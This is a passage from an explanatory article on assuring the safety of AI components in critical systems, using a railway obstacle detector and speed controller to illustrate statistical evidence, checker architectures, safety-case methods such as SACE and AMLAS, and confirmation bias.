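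*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes building the prior from the network's development instead. It divides the network's error rate into a part that no classifier could avoid, a part due to the network's structure and a part due to its training. Good development work should shrink the last two. This gives engineers a sensible list of things to examine, but deciding whether a well-chosen training set justifies 90% confidence, for example, is still largely a matter of judgement.

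A uniform prior can also mislead, even though it looks neutral. It treats every failure rate as equally likely, which is an assumption that nobody has justified. In one example from Zhao, Salako and colleagues, a car fleet has had one fatal accident and its owner wants to claim a rate of at most 4.12 per billion miles. Supporting that claim takes 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior and 3.88 billion with the conservative method, even though the conservative method starts from a strong belief that the cars are safe.

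Poor records can have a similar effect. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and show that a log that does not distinguish the two can lead to overconfident conclusions. If the assessor can only argue that the monitor's total failure rate is above zero, then after one failure of a known type, no amount of failure-free operation can restore the claim, because it cannot rule out the possibility that a good monitor never fails in that way. Gathering evidence about each type of failure before the trial avoids this problem.

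#### Carrying evidence to a new place or version

The same method can estimate how much evidence an old record provides after a change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatal accident, and the company wants to make the same claim in a second city. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate that the car needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for it. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. Relying on a doubtful comparison can therefore require more driving than starting again with a strong prior, which takes 69 million miles. The same calculation applies to a new software version.

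Evidence from an old setting also adds less as it accumulates. In a numerical example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle completes 200 scenarios without failure in its new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises the assessor's confidence only from 84.4% to about 89.9%, and further scenarios from the old setting add very little.

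#### Starting before the evidence is complete

Even 15 years is too long to wait, so some of the evidence has to come from a restricted first release, an approach Zhao, Banks and colleagues also favour. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) would allow deployment even if developers cannot yet demonstrate the final level of safety, provided that the expected risk is acceptable and feedback from operation can be relied on to reduce the uncertainty quickly. Without restrictions on speed and operating conditions, the first passengers would bear most of the risk if the safety estimate were too optimistic.

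### Moving part of the claim to a checker

A safety pattern can reduce the evidence needed by making the hardest claim about a component that engineers can verify. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses a complex channel paired with one so simple that it is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no faults.

Suppose the AI that chooses the train's speed would exceed a safe speed on one approach in 1,000, and assessors are 99% confident that the speed checker is perfect. The train is in danger only if the AI makes an error and the checker is imperfect. Even if an imperfect checker failed every time, the probability would be at most

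0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per approach.

Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per approach by testing the whole system would take 300,000 approaches without a failure, whereas demonstrating 10⁻³ for the AI takes 3,000. The rest of the evidence comes from analysing a few lines of code.

Multiplying is legitimate here because the checker's perfection is a fixed property that does not depend on which approach is difficult, whereas two imperfect channels may both fail on the same difficult approach. Engineers still have to show that the AI cannot disable the checker or supply the numbers the checker relies on. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues raise a less obvious problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*: an assessor's doubts about the two channels are themselves connected. If both teams took their braking figures from the same supplier, an error in those figures would undermine confidence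 in both channels.

Most of the remaining 1% of doubt should probably be about the checker's requirements. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its requirements. The accidents came from requirements that were wrong or incomplete. For example, a speed checker that correctly enforces a limit set for dry rails is still dangerous when the rails are slippery in autumn.

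This method does not work for a second neural network, because nobody can plausibly call the network perfect. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that different channels improve reliability, but they think it is very hard to establish by how much in any particular system. A second network may therefore make the train safer but not much easier to approve.

Detecting a person on the track remains the hard case. Thomas and Conrad expect a single machine-learning component, if carefully developed, to reach either no formal integrity level or an initial one, and most safety-critical uses need a higher level. They would make up the difference with the architecture, for example by adding conventional detectors and checks against maps. None of these is a possibly perfect checker for whether the track is clear, so the railway still needs a large number of test encounters.

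### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A test record, a proof about a checker and a trial with drivers support different claims, and a safety case has to connect them. Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for doing this. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole system. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, which covers a machine-learning component within that system.

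SACE starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life, and splits it into two claims that the developers must support. The first is that the system is safe within its defined operating context, because they have identified the hazardous scenarios and designed the system to deal with them. The second is that it remains safe outside that context. The developers must also give a separate argument for trusting important parts of the case, such as the list of hazardous scenarios. SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given and covers only work before deployment, so the safety target and monitoring after deployment have to come from elsewhere.

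AMLAS starts from the safety requirements that the system places on the component and has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For the train, the scope states what the detector is for and what happens when it is wrong. If verification reveals misses in low sun, the developers may have to return to the requirements and collect more data. Paterson and colleagues stress that a safety claim about a component holds only in the context of its system. Changing the detector from an adviser to a safety function therefore changes the scope, and the developers have to reconsider every later stage, even if they keep the same network.

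AMLAS mainly addresses conventional networks such as image classifiers. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) adds patterns for cars whose AI also follows spoken or written instructions. Safety cases for these cars need the further claim that the system refuses dangerous instructions, such as one to reverse towards a pedestrian.

The table outlines the main claims for the example train, on the assumption that in bounded operation the AI may lower the speed but never raise it above the conventional limit.

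| Claim | First needed in | Reuse when autonomy rises |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the AI cannot stop the train protection system from braking | Assisted operation | Yes, with new tests for each new connection |
| The driver receives warnings in time and can work without them | Assisted operation | Only while there is a driver |
| The detector finds people at the stated rate | Assisted operation | The test data, but the required rate becomes much stricter |
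| The system recognises when it is outside its operating conditions | Assisted operation | The check, but not the reaction to it |
| The AI cannot raise the speed above the conventional limit | Bounded operation | Yes, but it does not cover missed people |
| The driver keeps watching although the AI can slow the train | Bounded operation | No |
| Another channel catches enough of the detector's misses | Autonomous operation | New at this level |
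| The train reaches a safe state without help, and something covers the driver's other duties | Autonomous operation | New at this level |

The claims about separation and speed carry over best because they concern conventional components. The claims about the driver, which support most of the argument at the lower levels, carry over worst. SACE's second branch, which covers safety outside the operating context, also grows considerably. A clear message can be enough when a driver is already watching the track, but a driverless train has to detect that the fog is too thick and stop in a suitable place.

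### Average accuracy and consistency

Developers often report the percentage of images a detector gets right, but two detectors with the same percentage can pose very different risks. Suppose two detectors are both 99% accurate, but one misses people in a random 1% of images, while the other misses the same 1% of people in every image. If a person is in view for ten images, the first detector will miss them in all ten about once in 10²⁰ encounters, and the second will do so once in 100.

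*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of gap in general-purpose AI models. The test has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer every version in a family correctly on every repeated try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

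These figures do not transfer directly to a railway detector, and Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one model had already failed. The method is more useful. Engineers could vary one scene slightly, putting the person in a different coat, a few metres further away or under a lower sun, and count the family as passed only if the detector finds the person every time. This would expose successes that depend on luck, though it would not give a failure rate.

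A detector that only advises an attentive driver may still help if its average performance is good, because the driver can make up for some of its inconsistency. A detector that carries out the safety function itself has to be judged on each encounter with a person, because a high score on one person's images does not compensate for missing the next person completely.

### Confirmation bias in safety cases

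People who write a safety case usually want the system approved. They start from the claim that it is safe and look for support, so they can easily produce a long document that nobody has seriously tried to refute. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards. Templates can make this worse if a team fills in every box without asking whether the argument fits their system. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous.

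One remedy is to record doubts in the case itself. Bloomfield and Rushby call these doubts defeaters, and a finished case must either refute each one or accept it as a remaining risk. A defeater for the example train might be that its test recordings leave out people who stepped off the track before the train came close enough for anyone to label them. Engineers could answer it with trackside cameras, which would also show whether the detector had missed those people. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest trying to eliminate every reason the system might be unsafe, or writing a separate case against approval.

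They would also ask how strongly a piece of evidence favours the claim over its opposite. Suppose a detector passes 300 staged encounters without a miss. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 would do this 74% of the time, and a detector that misses one in 100 would do it only 5% of the time, so the result favours the better detector by a factor of about 15. If the engineers chose 300 easy scenes, both detectors would almost certainly pass and the result would barely distinguish between them, although it would look the same in the safety case.

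These remedies work only if someone has the knowledge and incentive to raise awkward doubts, which is a good reason to give the job to people outside the development team. Bloomfield and Rushby also set a very demanding standard, that no conceivable new information should change the conclusion. A detector on an open line can hardly meet it, since an unfamiliar obstacle could always change the conclusion. Many doubts will therefore remain as accepted risks, and the safety case should name who accepted them.
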